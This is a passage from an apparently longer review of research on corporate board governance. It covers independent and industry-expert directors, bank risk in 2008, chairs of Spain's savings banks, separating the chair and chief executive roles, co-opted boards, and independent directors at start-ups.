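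The average board had 13 members, so it seems unlikely that one of them could lower the company's return by nearly 3 percentage points simply by being independent. The estimate is better read as a sign that something about the position goes with worse results. Cavaco and colleagues think the reason is that independent directors lack information. They also consider whether directors who represent a large shareholder or a business partner have more reason to work hard. They favour the first explanation because industry experience removes the disadvantage, although experts might also work harder to protect their reputation in the industry.

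French boards are also unusual in that directors with ties to the company, other than executives, held 42 per cent of the seats. Many represented major shareholders, business partners or employees, and presumably knew a good deal about the company. An independent director might compare more favourably with a director whose tie is of another kind, such as the chief executive's lawyer.

The French figures also show how rules on independence can limit expertise on boards. About 40 per cent of independent directors had experience in the company's industry, compared with about 70 per cent of the other directors. The French study defined industry even more broadly than the American one, so few of the independent directors with industry experience may have known the company's particular business. In an earlier draft, Cavaco and colleagues found that financial experience made no significant difference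 to independent directors' results.

Independent directors were also associated with better results when they had attended the same elite school as another board member. Sharing a school with the chief executive made no significant difference. A new director probably learns more and persuades the others more easily if she already has something in common with a colleague. Such a connection could therefore make an independent expert less dependent on the chief executive for information.

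### When outsiders can find things out

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied two American rule changes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. In 2003, the main stock exchanges began to require boards to have a majority of independent directors. Duchin and colleagues estimated the effect of the directors whom the rules forced companies to add by comparing companies that did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000 with companies that already did.

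They measured how hard each company was to understand by looking at the professional analysts who forecast its profits. A company counted as hard to understand if it had few analysts and their forecasts disagreed and turned out badly wrong. The table gives the main estimates, as Tung reports them, for the quarter of companies that were easiest to understand and the quarter that were hardest. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets.

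| Change after a 10 per cent rise in the proportion of independent directors | Information cheapest | Information most costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual share return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

Across all companies the effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers had often found no effect. Companies seemed to allow only slightly for the difference when choosing their boards. According to Tung, the proportion of independent directors was 2.7 per cent lower where information was hardest to get than where it was easiest to get.

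Most high-risk ventures are among the companies where information is hard for outsiders to get, so these results suggest that independent directors may lower their profits and market value. Financial results alone don't show whether those directors oversee risk well. At a chemicals company, for example, profits might fall because the outsiders made it slow down and test more, which would be a good reason, or because they did not understand the business and made poor decisions.

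Tung adds that analysts are only a rough guide to what directors can learn, because directors have much better access to the company. Managers can also make forecasting easier or harder by choosing how much to tell analysts.

Duchin and colleagues also tested whether directors' expertise explained their results, and found that it had no significant effect on performance. But they measured whether directors had financial expertise, worked at a university, or were executives or consultants at another company. None of these shows that a director knew the industry. An executive at a supermarket chain, for example, has business experience that won't help her much in overseeing a drug trial. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the studies that favour industry experts.

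A study that did measure industry experience suggests it matters most at the companies where ordinary outsiders did worst. Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012), in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?*, examined companies in the S&P 1500, a broader index of American shares, from 2000 to 2008. Companies with a larger share of independent industry experts had higher market values relative to the value of their assets in the accounts. Independent directors without industry experience made no significant difference. The gain from experts was significant at companies that spent money on research and development and at those that analysts found hard to follow, but not at companies without such spending or at those that were easy to follow.

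These findings are consistent with each other if an opaque company needs outsiders who already understand its business. That is the most useful conclusion from the research on ordinary companies, though it rests on comparing two studies with different methods. Masulis and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, relied partly on the number of nearby companies in the same industry. Those companies could affect a firm's value in other ways, such as by improving its supply of skilled staff.

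They also found that the more powerful the chief executive, the less likely the company was to have independent industry experts on its board. Companies with these experts corrected their past accounts less often too, but mainly where the chief executive was less entrenched. Companies with a dominant chief executive therefore seem less likely to benefit from such directors even when they have them.

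### Banks and the 2008 crisis

Banks are the best place to look for an effect on risk itself, because the 2008 financial crisis exposed many of them to the same shock at about the same time. The crisis is also a good test of independence without expertise. Masulis and colleagues cite work by Pozen reporting that independent directors made up about 80 per cent of the boards of the banks that got into trouble. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that, before Citigroup's enormous losses on mortgage-related assets, none of its independent directors had extensive experience in banking and finance. After the losses, the bank announced plans to appoint directors who did.

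A 2011 study by Renée Adams, cited by Masulis and colleagues, compared American banks that received money from the government's rescue programme with banks that did not. The rescued banks had more independent boards, which she called her "most surprising result". This does not show that independence caused the rescues, because some banks that took the money were in no immediate danger, and larger banks may differ from smaller ones in both their boards and their dealings with the government. But the result is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that independent directors keep banks safe.

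The evidence on adding financial experts to boards is discouraging. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied the independent directors of American banks. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among those directors took more risk, measured from either balance sheets or market prices. These banks performed slightly better while times were good, but much worse during the crisis.

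In a 2010 version of their study, which covered a broad sample of American financial institutions, Minton and colleagues reported that a larger share of independent directors was associated with lower market-based measures of risk. Independence and financial expertise thus seemed to have opposite effects. They also found that the link between expertise and losses during the crisis was stronger at larger banks, while the results on independence and performance in the crisis were mixed. In these studies, the evidence on expertise is therefore firmer than the evidence on independence, which may have reduced risk a little without protecting banks during the crisis.

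Similarly, Almandoz and Tilcsik linked bankers on the board to the failure of community banks in uncertain times, although they counted bankers, not independent directors with financial expertise.

### Why an expert may favour more risk

A director who works faithfully for shareholders can have good reason to support a risky strategy, because shareholders keep the gains and can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes depositors $92 million. A safe strategy will certainly raise the assets to $102 million. A risky one has an equal chance of raising them to $114 million or reducing them to $88 million.

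| | Safe strategy | Risky strategy, good result | Risky strategy, bad result | Risky strategy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $102m | $114m | $88m | $101m |
| Left for shareholders | $10m | $22m | $0 | $11m |
| Loss to depositors or their insurer | $0 | $0 | $4m | $2m |

The risky strategy is worse overall because it leaves the bank with $1 million less on average. But on average the shareholders gain $1 million, while the depositors, or the public fund that insures them, lose $2 million. A director who considers only the shareholders should therefore choose the risky strategy.

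A financial expert is better able to find such a strategy and understand why it is profitable. A director with no background in banking may vote against it because she finds it confusing, which protects the depositors by accident. Greater knowledge can therefore make a board more dangerous to outsiders, even if every director is honest and independent of management.

Minton and colleagues think their results fit this account, in which experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders beforehand but turned out badly. They also reported in a 2012 version of the paper that powerful chief executives picking compliant experts did not explain the results, which suggests that the experts were not simply failing to be independent.

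At least two other explanations are possible. The experts may have made the same mistake as the managers, for instance by trusting models that assigned a very low probability to a nationwide fall in house prices. Or banks may have already planned to move into complicated investments and recruited directors who understood them for that reason. The slightly better results before the crisis don't help to choose between these explanations, since risky banks tend to do well in a boom whatever their directors believe.

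The remedy depends on the explanation. If the experts shared a blind spot, a bank could recruit directors with different training. If they understood the risk and accepted it on the shareholders' behalf, directors with different training might approve it too, so the board would need a legal duty to protect depositors, or a regulator would have to limit the risk.

The interests at stake also help explain why industry experts look so much better in the studies of accounting. False accounts usually harm shareholders when they come to light, and they harm directors too. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that outside directors of companies that correct their accounts tend to lose seats on other boards. An expert on the audit committee therefore has reason to object to manipulation for her own sake, for the shareholders' sake and because of the law, and her experience helps her notice it.

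Industry expertise may make little difference when directors don't see a problem as their committee's responsibility. Besides adjusting the accounts, managers can raise reported profit by changing what the company does, for example by postponing spending until next year. This usually breaks no accounting rule. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between industry experts on the audit committee and such changes, and suggested that the committee worries less about them because they are less likely to cause a scandal. At an oil refinery, the postponed spending might be maintenance, and a director could understand the risks of delaying an inspection and still not treat it as her committee's business.

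### From accounts to accidents

None of these studies counted explosions, injuries or unsafe products. The closest they come to a safety failure is a bank's collapse, which can harm people outside the company. The banking results are therefore especially relevant to high-risk ventures. However, a bank's managers can increase its risk by buying different securities, while a chemicals company's risk depends on pipes, valves and people.

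Rare accidents would be difficult to study this way. If expert directors halved the annual chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years with experts and another 2,300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Wang and colleagues' main sample had 2,744 company-years. Even a large study could therefore miss a valuable effect, so finding no significant difference in disasters would not show that the experts had no effect.

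Researchers could instead count overdue safety inspections at several refineries before and after a process engineer joined each board's safety committee. Refineries that were already planning to improve might be more likely to recruit an engineer, so researchers would need to compare them with similar refineries that had the same plans but had not yet found one. They would also have to check that the inspections had taken place, since managers can make a backlog disappear by changing the due dates.

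## How much does the chair matter?

Wang and colleagues found that companies with industry experts on the board had cleaner accounts only if those experts sat on the audit committee. A director's effectiveness therefore seems to depend on her role as well as her knowledge, and the chair has the most influential role on a board.

### What a chair can do that other directors cannot

A chair normally has one vote, like any other director. Her extra influence comes from setting the agenda and running the meetings. Balsam, Puthenpurackal and Upadhyay (2011), in *The impact of an outside board chair on firm value*, point out that she also determines the amount, quality and timing of the information the board gets from managers. Spencer Stuart's *The independent board chair* adds that independent chairs see and approve the board's papers before the other directors do. A director who is worried about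 a dam's foundations can ask a question at the end of a meeting, but the chair can give the subject the first hour, require the test results in advance and tell the chief engineer to attend.

A chair's control of the board papers may matter most when managers are secretive. In the worked example above, independent experts stopped only 13 per cent of bad decisions when managers withheld information. If a determined chair raised the board's chance of getting the information from 20 to 50 per cent, the same board would stop 32 per cent. But a chair can demand only the reports she knows to ask for, so one who doesn't understand the technology may unknowingly approve incomplete papers.

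The chair also leads the dismissal of a chief executive. By talking to each director privately, she can find out that most share the same doubts before anyone has to risk speaking first. Benjamin Rosen was chairman of the computer maker Compaq when it fired its chief executive in 1991, and he had been with the company since it began. A chief executive who is also the chair would have to organise his own removal. Goyal and Park, cited by Balsam and colleagues, found that dismissals depended less on the firm's performance when one person held both jobs.

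A committee chair, such as Zico Kolter at OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has similar powers over a single subject.

### Spain's savings banks

Some of the most detailed evidence on what a chair needs to know comes from Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*. They had no shareholders, and their governing bodies included local and regional governments, founders, depositors and employees. Part of their profits went to social and cultural programmes. The cajas lent heavily during a property boom in which Spanish house prices more than doubled between 1999 and 2007. By July 2009, after the boom had ended, non-performing loans, which borrowers were failing to repay on time, made up less than 2 per cent of lending at the soundest cajas and more than 7 per cent at the weakest.

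Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, investigated whether the difference came from luck, badly designed boards or chairs who did not understand banking. They collected the chairs' biographies from the cajas' websites, press offices, company records and newspapers, and coded three things about each chair:

- whether he had postgraduate education, meaning a master's degree, a doctorate or studies abroad
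- whether he had previous banking experience
- whether he had previously held public office

About a third of the 45 most recent chairs had postgraduate education and half had banking experience. The two traits were almost uncorrelated, which made it easier to estimate their effects separately.

Bad loans build up over years, and a caja in trouble may replace its chair. Cuñat and Garicano therefore averaged the backgrounds of everyone who had chaired each caja since 2001, weighting each chair by years in the job. If a former banker had been chair for six of the nine years, the caja scored two-thirds for banking experience.

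### Board rules and the chair's background

The formal rules for appointing the board explained little. Neither the share of seats that governments filled nor the concentration of seats in a few groups had a significant link with bad loans. The exception was founders' seats. An extra 11 percentage points of these went with about half a percentage point less in bad loans, going by the paper's table of estimates. (The text of the paper gives 4.9 points, apparently through a misplaced decimal.)

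The rules were also a poor guide to who sat on the board, because politicians often filled seats meant for depositors or employees. When Cuñat and Garicano counted the actual politicians, they found that cajas with more of them on the board had made fewer property loans. But this result came largely from three Basque cajas, which had very political boards and lent cautiously. Once they accounted for those three, a larger share of politicians was associated with more bad loans. With fewer than 40 cajas in the sample, the study could easily have missed other effects of the board, so it doesn't show that board rules are unimportant.

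The chair's background had a clearer link with bad loans. In simplified form, for 37 cajas, the main estimate was

bad loans = 4.29 − 0.96G − 1.24B + 0.82P + size effect

where bad loans are a percentage of all loans, and G, B and P are the shares of the period in which the chair had postgraduate education, banking experience and a past in public office. The next table shows how the estimates change with the method. The last column uses median regression, which gives less weight to extreme cases.

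| Chair's background | All three together | Each on its own | All three, median regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate education | −0.96 | −0.77 (not significant) | −0.81 (not significant) |
| Banking experience | −1.24 | −1.16 | −1.62 |
| Public office | +0.82 (weakly significant) | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.04 |

Banking experience is the only one of the three that remains significant throughout, but the main estimate is consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The education result also loses significance if the sample includes Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which Cuñat and Garicano left out because the Bank of Spain had taken it over and appeared to be counting its bad loans by a stricter standard.

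The estimates are large compared with the average bad-loan rate of about 4 per cent. A caja whose chairs had held public office and had neither postgraduate education nor banking experience would have a bad-loan rate about 3 percentage points higher than one whose chairs had both and had never held public office. For an average caja, with €19.8 billion of loans, the difference is almost €600 million. Cuñat and Garicano calculated that, if the chairs' backgrounds caused the differences, having the best type of chair at every caja would have reduced bad loans by €16 billion in total.

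They acknowledge that they could not prove this, because a well-run caja may find it easier to recruit a good chair and may also have better loan officers. They did find that cajas with educated or experienced chairs had put about 6 percentage points less of their lending into property, which is a plausible way for the chair to have made a difference.

Four cajas in Andalusia, which operated under similar rules, illustrate the pattern. An economist with a doctorate had led Unicaja since 1991, and 2.9 per cent of its loans were bad in 2009. At CajaSur, whose last three chairs were Catholic priests, the figure was 7.8 per cent. But Unicaja's chair had also held a senior post in the regional government, so a political past did not rule out expertise.

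### Why did expertise look better in Spain than in America?

The Spanish results seem to contradict those of Minton and colleagues, who linked financial experts to greater risk and larger losses at American banks. This may be because the cajas had no shareholders to profit from risks that fell mostly on depositors, so a chair who understood the danger of property lending had less reason to accept it.

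The cajas' earlier profits fit this explanation fairly well. In 2006, during the boom, cajas with educated chairs earned about 0.2 percentage points more on their assets than the others, and the estimate for banking experience was similar but less certain. If the unqualified chairs had made a reasonable bet that happened to fail, their cajas should have earned more that year instead. Chairs who had held public office look more like they gambled, because their cajas earned more in 2006 and had more bad loans later. But those cajas had not lent significantly more to property, so it is unclear what the gamble would have been.

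### Which kind of experience?

García-Cestona and Sagarra (2022), in *Governance, human capital and politicisation of Spanish banks*, returned to the subject with more data, from 42 cajas and 16 commercial banks between 2004 and 2009. They counted a chair's years at other banks separately from his years at the current one, rather than recording only whether he had banking experience.

In the later study, each year of experience at the current bank was associated with about 0.016 percentage points less in bad loans, and with lower risk on two other measures. Years at other banks made no significant difference to bad loans. These results support an effect of experience, but a much smaller one than in the earlier study. Ten years at the same bank would reduce bad loans by about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 1.24 for banking experience in the earlier study.

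The two pairs of researchers also seem to define banking experience differently. Cuñat and Garicano found it in half of the caja chairs, while García-Cestona and Sagarra found that only 5 of 67 had worked at another bank. Cuñat and Garicano presumably counted many people who had made their careers inside the caja, whom most definitions of independence would exclude. With so few outsiders among the chairs, neither study provides much evidence about experienced bankers who arrive from elsewhere.

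The chair's education helped only at the highest level. At banks whose chair had a doctorate in business or economics or a prestigious MBA, bad loans rose by about 0.8 percentage points less during the crisis than at other banks. An ordinary economics degree made no significant difference. Chairs with the highest degrees showed weak signs of having taken more risk before the crisis, which is closer to the American pattern.

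García-Cestona and Sagarra found that a chair's political past had almost no effect. The estimated effect on bad loans was close to zero both before and during the crisis. The case against political chairs is therefore weaker than the first study suggested. But politicians who chair technical ventures, as they did at Berlin's much-delayed airport, may still lack relevant knowledge.

The later study also found that cajas with more seats for depositors and employees had higher profits and lower risk in the crisis than those with more seats for founders. Depositors and employees had a lot to lose if a caja failed, so they had good reason to object to dangerous lending whether or not they were experts.

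### Chairs who ran the bank

The main difficulty in applying the Spanish evidence to independent chairs is that many caja chairs were executives. A 1985 law allowed the cajas to have executive chairs with executive salaries. García-Cestona and Sagarra classed 24 of the 67 chairs as executive and 43 as non-executive. But Cuñat and Garicano say that caja chairs had important executive roles "by law or in practice". They explain their results in terms of what a chief executive needs to know.

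Their study is therefore largely evidence that the person running a bank should understand banking. An independent chair who oversees a separate chief executive also needs to follow a technical argument, but she doesn't approve the loans, so her knowledge could have a much smaller effect. The effect could be larger in a crisis, if she were the only person able to challenge a chief executive who was making a mistake. Neither study estimates the effect of knowledge separately for non-executive chairs.

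García-Cestona and Sagarra compared cajas with executive and non-executive chairs. Those with executive chairs earned about 0.2 percentage points more on their assets, and their bad loans rose by about 0.9 points less in the crisis. Executive chairs were also more likely to have held political posts (71 per cent against 35 per cent). These figures do not support the idea that a non-executive chair was enough to make a caja safer.

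### Separating the chair from the chief executive

Reformers have long argued that a chief executive who chairs the board is judging their own performance. Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997), in *Leadership structure*, replied that separating the two roles has drawbacks too. An outside chair has to learn what the chief executive already knows, someone has to monitor the chair, and people may be unsure who is in charge.

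In a sample of 661 large American companies at the end of 1988, 535 had one person as both chief executive and chair, 93 had a separate chair, and 33 had no chair. Only 17 of the 93 separate chairs had never worked for the company or an affiliate. Most of the others were former chief executives, who often stayed on temporarily while their successors proved themselves, a practice called "passing the baton".

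Brickley and colleagues followed 50 fairly new chief executives who were not yet chairs. Over the next five years, 24 became chair and seven left the company. The median annual share return was 5 per cent under those who became chair and −28 per cent under those who left. Companies apparently used the chair as a reward for good results, so chief executives gained control of the board's agenda when their success had already made them hard to challenge.

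This practice makes simple comparisons misleading. A company with separate roles may just have a new chief executive on probation, whom the board may be readier to dismiss. That could explain part of Goyal and Park's result. Brickley and colleagues found no sign that separation improved performance. In 1988 the median return on capital was 15.2 per cent at companies that combined the roles and 13.8 per cent at those that separated them, but over the next three years the two groups were almost level. Share prices also did not react significantly, on average, when 102 companies announced that they were splitting the roles or when 162 announced that they were combining them.

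Splitting the chair and chief executive roles under pressure may even do harm. Dey, Engel and Liu (2011) found in *CEO and board chair roles* that companies that split them because investors demanded it had lower share returns at the announcement and worse results afterwards. The results were worst at companies whose circumstances made a combined role more likely. Investors don't choose their targets at random, so some of these companies may have been heading for trouble anyway. *CEO-Board Chair Separation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) compares three types of separation and similarly concludes that a company needs a better reason than "best practice" to split the roles, especially if doing so takes the chair away from a serving chief executive.

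Balsam and colleagues looked only at outside chairs, who had never been executives of the company, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the S&P 1500, the share of companies with such a chair rose from 16 to 25 per cent between 1996 and 2005. These companies had higher market values relative to their assets, and the link held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. *The Determinants and Performance Impact of Outside Board Leadership* (2016), the published version, reports the same positive link.

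The benefit was larger where the chief executive was powerful or where investors found the company hard to monitor, for example because it spent heavily on research. It was smaller at large, old or diversified companies, where an outsider has more to learn. A young rocket company with a dominant founder therefore seems a good candidate for an outside chair. But Balsam and colleagues also found that companies were less likely to have one if the chief executive had long been in the job or owned many shares, so the companies that would benefit most may be the least likely to appoint one.

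These results seem to conflict with those of Duchin and colleagues, who found that adding outside directors harmed companies that outsiders could not easily understand. An outside chair may be better able to understand such a company than other outside directors, because she can demand information and usually spends more time on the job. The outside chairs in the study had also served on their boards longer than other outside directors, so many already knew the company.

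Yu (2023), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, reviewed 314 studies of whether one person should be both CEO and chair. The results were mixed, which Yu attributes to differences in how researchers measured performance, chose their samples and handled the selection problem. American boards have moved towards separating the roles anyway. IMD's *The perfect power couple* reports that 61 per cent of S&P 500 boards had separate roles in 2025. Only 42 per cent had an independent chair, so almost a third of the separate chairs were not independent.

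This research measures profits or share prices, so its mixed results don't show whether separation improves the oversight of danger. The argument for separation in a high-risk venture rests mainly on the chair's powers, especially control over what the board hears.

### Choosing a chair for what she knows

Individual chairs seem to differ a good deal. *Do board chairs matter?* (Withers and Fitza, 2017) covered 1,828 American chairs who were not also chief executives, and attributed about 9 per cent of the variation in company performance to who the chair was. However, it had only about three and a half yearly observations per chair, so a chair's skill is hard to separate from luck.

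Boards appear to value knowledge in a chair. *That special someone* (Krause, Semadeni and Withers, 2016) examined which S&P 500 boards regarded their chair as a valuable resource. Boards were more likely to do so if the chair had more human capital (roughly, skills and experience). Good connections increased the likelihood if the chair was independent, but reduced it if the chair was the current or a former chief executive. The study measured boards' opinions of their chairs, not the quality of oversight, and a board might value a chair's commercial advice without ever asking about safety.

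Independence also doesn't determine how a chair will use her knowledge. Krause (2016) points out in *Being the CEO's boss* that researchers long assumed boards separate the roles of chair and chief executive to gain control over the chief executive, but that some chairs see their job as helping him succeed. Spencer Stuart describes independent chairs as important mentors to chief executives. A chair who acts as a mentor will often have to judge decisions she helped to make.

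### Spain's rules on experience

Cuñat and Garicano proposed dividing the chair's job in two. Someone with advanced knowledge of banking would chair the caja, and a representative of society, who would not need that knowledge, would chair the foundation that spent the caja's profits.

Spain tightened its rules in 2010 with a decree that required the cajas' top executives and political representatives to have more banking experience and education, and cut public authorities' maximum share of votes from 50 to 40 per cent. Further reforms followed in 2013. According to LSE's *Addressing a significant 'hidden' factor behind Spain's failed banks*, the research influenced the new rules, and the International Monetary Fund cited it in 2012 when Spain needed money to rescue its banks.

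It is almost impossible to tell whether the rules improved lending. García-Cestona and Sagarra say that the 2010 measures came too late for most cajas, and they ended their data in 2009 because mergers and new rules had changed the sector so much. By the end of 2012, only 12 of the 45 cajas from 2007 remained. Only the two smallest had stayed out of the restructuring, and two are too few to show what better-qualified chairs might have achieved.

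## Does it matter when independent directors join a company?

An independent director can join a company too late to oversee it effectively. If she joins after the chief executive, she may owe him her seat, and if the company is already several years old, its founders and investors may have settled the main questions without her. Researchers have studied these two problems separately, and the evidence for the first is stronger.

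### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They reason that chief executives have some influence over almost every nomination, even at companies where a committee of independent directors formally makes the choice. They use two main measures:

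co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who were there before the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Take a board of ten with eight independent directors, five of whom arrived after the chief executive. The other two are the chief executive himself and a finance director who was already on the board. Then

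independence = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

co-option = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

non-co-opted independence = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

This board is very independent by the usual measure, but only three of its ten directors are independent and got their seats without the chief executive's help. The other seven can outvote them. If two of those three retire and he helps choose two new independent directors, the share of independent directors stays at 0.8, while the share who are both independent and not co-opted falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

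A change of chief executive has the opposite effect. If an outsider replaces him tomorrow, all eight independent directors will have joined the board before the new chief executive, so co-option drops to zero and non-co-opted independence rises to 0.8, even though the independent directors are the same eight people.

Coles and colleagues applied these measures to companies in the S&P 1500 between 1996 and 2010. On average, independent directors held 69 per cent of seats, but 47 per cent of directors had joined after the chief executive, and only about a third were independent directors who had joined before. Co-option rose steadily with the chief executive's time in office, while the share of independent directors stayed much the same, so an investor who looked only at that share would miss the change. The rise in co-option fits Hermalin and Weisbach's prediction that successful chief executives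 gain influence over their boards.

### Dismissal, pay and investment

Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. On a fully co-opted board, the link was only about 7 per cent as strong as average.

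The same increase of one standard deviation was associated with 7 per cent more pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. That pay was no more closely tied to the share price, so the extra money doesn't look like compensation for taking more risk. Capital spending was also 3 per cent higher, but this is harder to judge because the company might have spent the money on an unnecessary factory or on a second cooling system for a useful one.

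Once the researchers had allowed for co-option, the overall share of independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay. Independent directors who joined under the chief executive seemed to be weak monitors, while those who were there before him were associated with lower pay, less investment and a stronger link between results and dismissal. Directors apparently find it easier to dismiss a chief executive they hired, even though that means admitting their own mistake, than one who helped to bring them onto the board.

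The evidence on dismissals has two weaknesses. Companies rarely announce that they have fired someone, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. This would include a 55-year-old who left for a better job but miss a 62-year-old whom the board forced out. Their estimates also link higher co-option to more of these departures at companies with average share returns, which is odd if co-opted boards protect chief executives. A likely reason is that co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office, so it tends to be highest just before he leaves. The results are therefore better evidence of how boards respond to poor performance than of how safe a chief executive's job is overall.

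### Did co-option cause the weaker monitoring?

A capable chief executive may get more pay and more influence over appointments without either causing the other. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. They also checked whether the chief executive's long tenure or the directors' newness to the board, rather than co-option, explained the results, and found that neither did.

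Their other test used the stock exchange rules requiring independent majorities, which Duchin and colleagues also studied. Most companies that fell short complied by adding independent directors, who necessarily joined after the serving chief executive. The reform therefore made these boards more co-opted as well as more independent, and its timing had nothing to do with the chief executive's performance.

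The table compares the main estimates with those from the rule change. A positive figure in the first row means co-option weakens the link between poor returns and dismissal.

| Effect of co-option on | Main estimate | Estimate from the rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between returns and dismissal | 2.00 | 8.92 (weakly significant) |
| Chief executive's pay (logarithm) | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Investment | 0.006 | 0.010 (not significant) |

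All three effects have the same direction as before, but only the one on pay is clearly significant, and it is suspiciously large. Taken literally, an estimate of 0.84 means that going from no co-option to full co-option would more than double the chief executive's pay. The method also assumes that the other reforms of the time affected both groups of companies equally, which is doubtful because companies that had to rebuild their boards probably had more to change elsewhere too. The rule change makes it more believable that co-option has some effect, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the size.

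In Duchin and colleagues' study, most of the outside directors whom the rules forced companies to add joined under a serving chief executive. The disappointing results at companies that outsiders found hard to understand may therefore partly reflect when these directors joined, as well as how little they could find out.

### When protection from dismissal is useful

A chief executive who fears for his job may avoid research that could fail. Coles and colleagues suggest that co-option could help, and mention preliminary results associating it with higher market values at companies that depended heavily on research or other specialised knowledge. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted directors, especially co-opted independent directors, were more innovative. It attributes this to the chief executive's pay and job depending less on results.

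This protection could help or harm a high-risk venture. A chief executive who knows that his board will tolerate a bad year can postpone a rocket launch to repeat a test, but he can also keep a flawed engine design for years after a more sceptical board would have made him drop it. Neither patents nor share prices would show which is more common.

Co-option is also a poor measure for young companies. If the founder is still the chief executive, almost everyone else on the board joined after him, so non-co-opted independence is usually zero. A founder who appoints a strong independent director in the first month gets the same score as one who waits ten years. Researchers have to measure when directors join relative to the company's founding to see whether that difference matters.

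### How control of a start-up changes

For their 2026 *Journal of Finance* study, Ewens and Malenko identified the directors of 7,780 start-ups mainly from Form D filings. American companies file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately, and must list their directors on it. They combined the filings with a commercial database and classified the remaining directors by hand as executives, investors or independents.

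After the first round of venture capital, executives (typically the founders) controlled 48 per cent of boards and investors controlled 20 per cent. Neither side controlled the remaining 32 per cent. By the second round, this shared control was the most common arrangement. By the fourth, investors controlled more than 60 per cent of boards.

After the second funding round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie. Suppose the investors want to sell the company in its fifth year to return money to their backers, but the founders want to wait until the tenth. If either side had a majority, it could impose its preferred date. An independent director can hold out for a compromise, such as the seventh year. If both sides expect this, investors may be more willing to put in money, and founders may be more willing to put in years of work.

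The appointments fit this account. Start-ups were more likely to have an independent director after the first round if one of their investors had an unusual record of replacing chief executives. They were less likely to have one with a tie-breaking vote if an investor had backed their founder or chief executive before, presumably because the two sides already trusted each other.

Independent directors usually don't hold the tie-breaking vote for long. When shared control of a board gave way to control by one side from one year to the next, investors took control 85 per cent of the time. Later independent directors acted more as advisers and were less likely to have founded a company themselves. Some of these later appointments had a legal reason, since listed companies need a majority of independent directors. Companies approaching a stock market listing were much more likely to add an independent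 director than companies approaching a sale.

An independent director's tie-breaking vote matters only when the other directors are evenly split, which is its main limitation for overseeing danger. If the founders and investors of a reactor company both want to start the reactor before the tests are complete, they outvote the independent director four to one. They may well agree, because delay costs both groups money and most of the harm from an accident could fall on other people. A director who joined to settle disputes between the two groups lacks the votes to protect anyone else, and may also lack the knowledge.

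### Why the usual timing may not be the best timing

Ewens and Malenko describe when independent directors join start-ups and test explanations for the timing, but they do not test whether start-ups that appoint one earlier do better. The second round may be the usual time simply because that is when founders and investors have roughly equal power.

That balance changes with the supply of money. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled about 60 per cent of boards after the second round. For those that started in 2013, the figure was about 25 per cent. Investors had more money to invest, so founders could bargain harder. Amazon's cloud computing service, introduced in 2006, had a similar effect because many internet start-ups no longer needed to buy their own computers. In the industries that benefited most, investors became about a quarter less likely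 to control the board at the first large financing. Cheaper computing reduces the capital a founder needs, but it has no obvious bearing on how much oversight the company needs.

Start-ups that reach a fourth funding round are the ones that survived and kept raising money, so comparing their boards with those of first-round companies mixes the effect of age with the effect of success. Selection is a problem here too, because a start-up that adds an independent director when its investors often replace founders is probably heading for more conflict anyway.

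### Do start-ups with early outside directors do better?

Venugopal and Yerramilli (2024) tried to answer this question directly in *Non-Executive Directors at Early-Stage Startups*, following 30,205 start-ups founded between 2005 and 2015 that had reached series A, usually the first large financing round after seed money. About a third appointed a non-executive director at that stage. Most of these start-ups chose someone who had not invested in the company, the study's closest equivalent to an independent director.

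The study's counts imply that about 37 per cent of start-ups with an early non-executive director reached the next financing round, compared with about 28 per cent of the others. But promising start-ups may find it easier to attract directors. *Outside Directors at Early-Stage Startups* (Venugopal and Yerramilli, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that start-ups were more likely to appoint outside directors if they were already performing better and had less serious conflicts with their investors.

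To get around this, they used the number of people in each start-up's city who had recently been directors or senior executives. A start-up with many such people nearby can find a director more easily, whatever its prospects. This number predicted early appointments fairly well, with an F-statistic of 26.7, compared with about 3.4 for the similar method in Wang and colleagues' study of industry experts. By this method, start-ups with early non-executive directors went on to raise more money, obtain more patents and more often reach a sale or, especially, a stock market listing.

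This is the best evidence that early outside directors help young companies, but it isn't conclusive. Experienced executives can also join a start-up as managers, and they may move to a city because its technology companies are already doing well. The analysis allows for lasting differences between cities and for differences between years, but not for a boom in one city. The data came largely from public databases that users contribute to, and these probably cover successful start-ups better. If nobody recorded the directors of an obscure company that later failed, the study would count it as having had none. Venugopal and Yerramilli call this kind of bias a serious concern.

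The type of director mattered too. Start-ups whose early directors were investors raised more money later and were more likely to be sold or listed. Those with directors who had not invested obtained more patents and, if they were sold or listed, were more likely to list than to be sold. Investors may bring useful contacts and press for a sale, while other directors may be more sympathetic to founders who want to stay independent.

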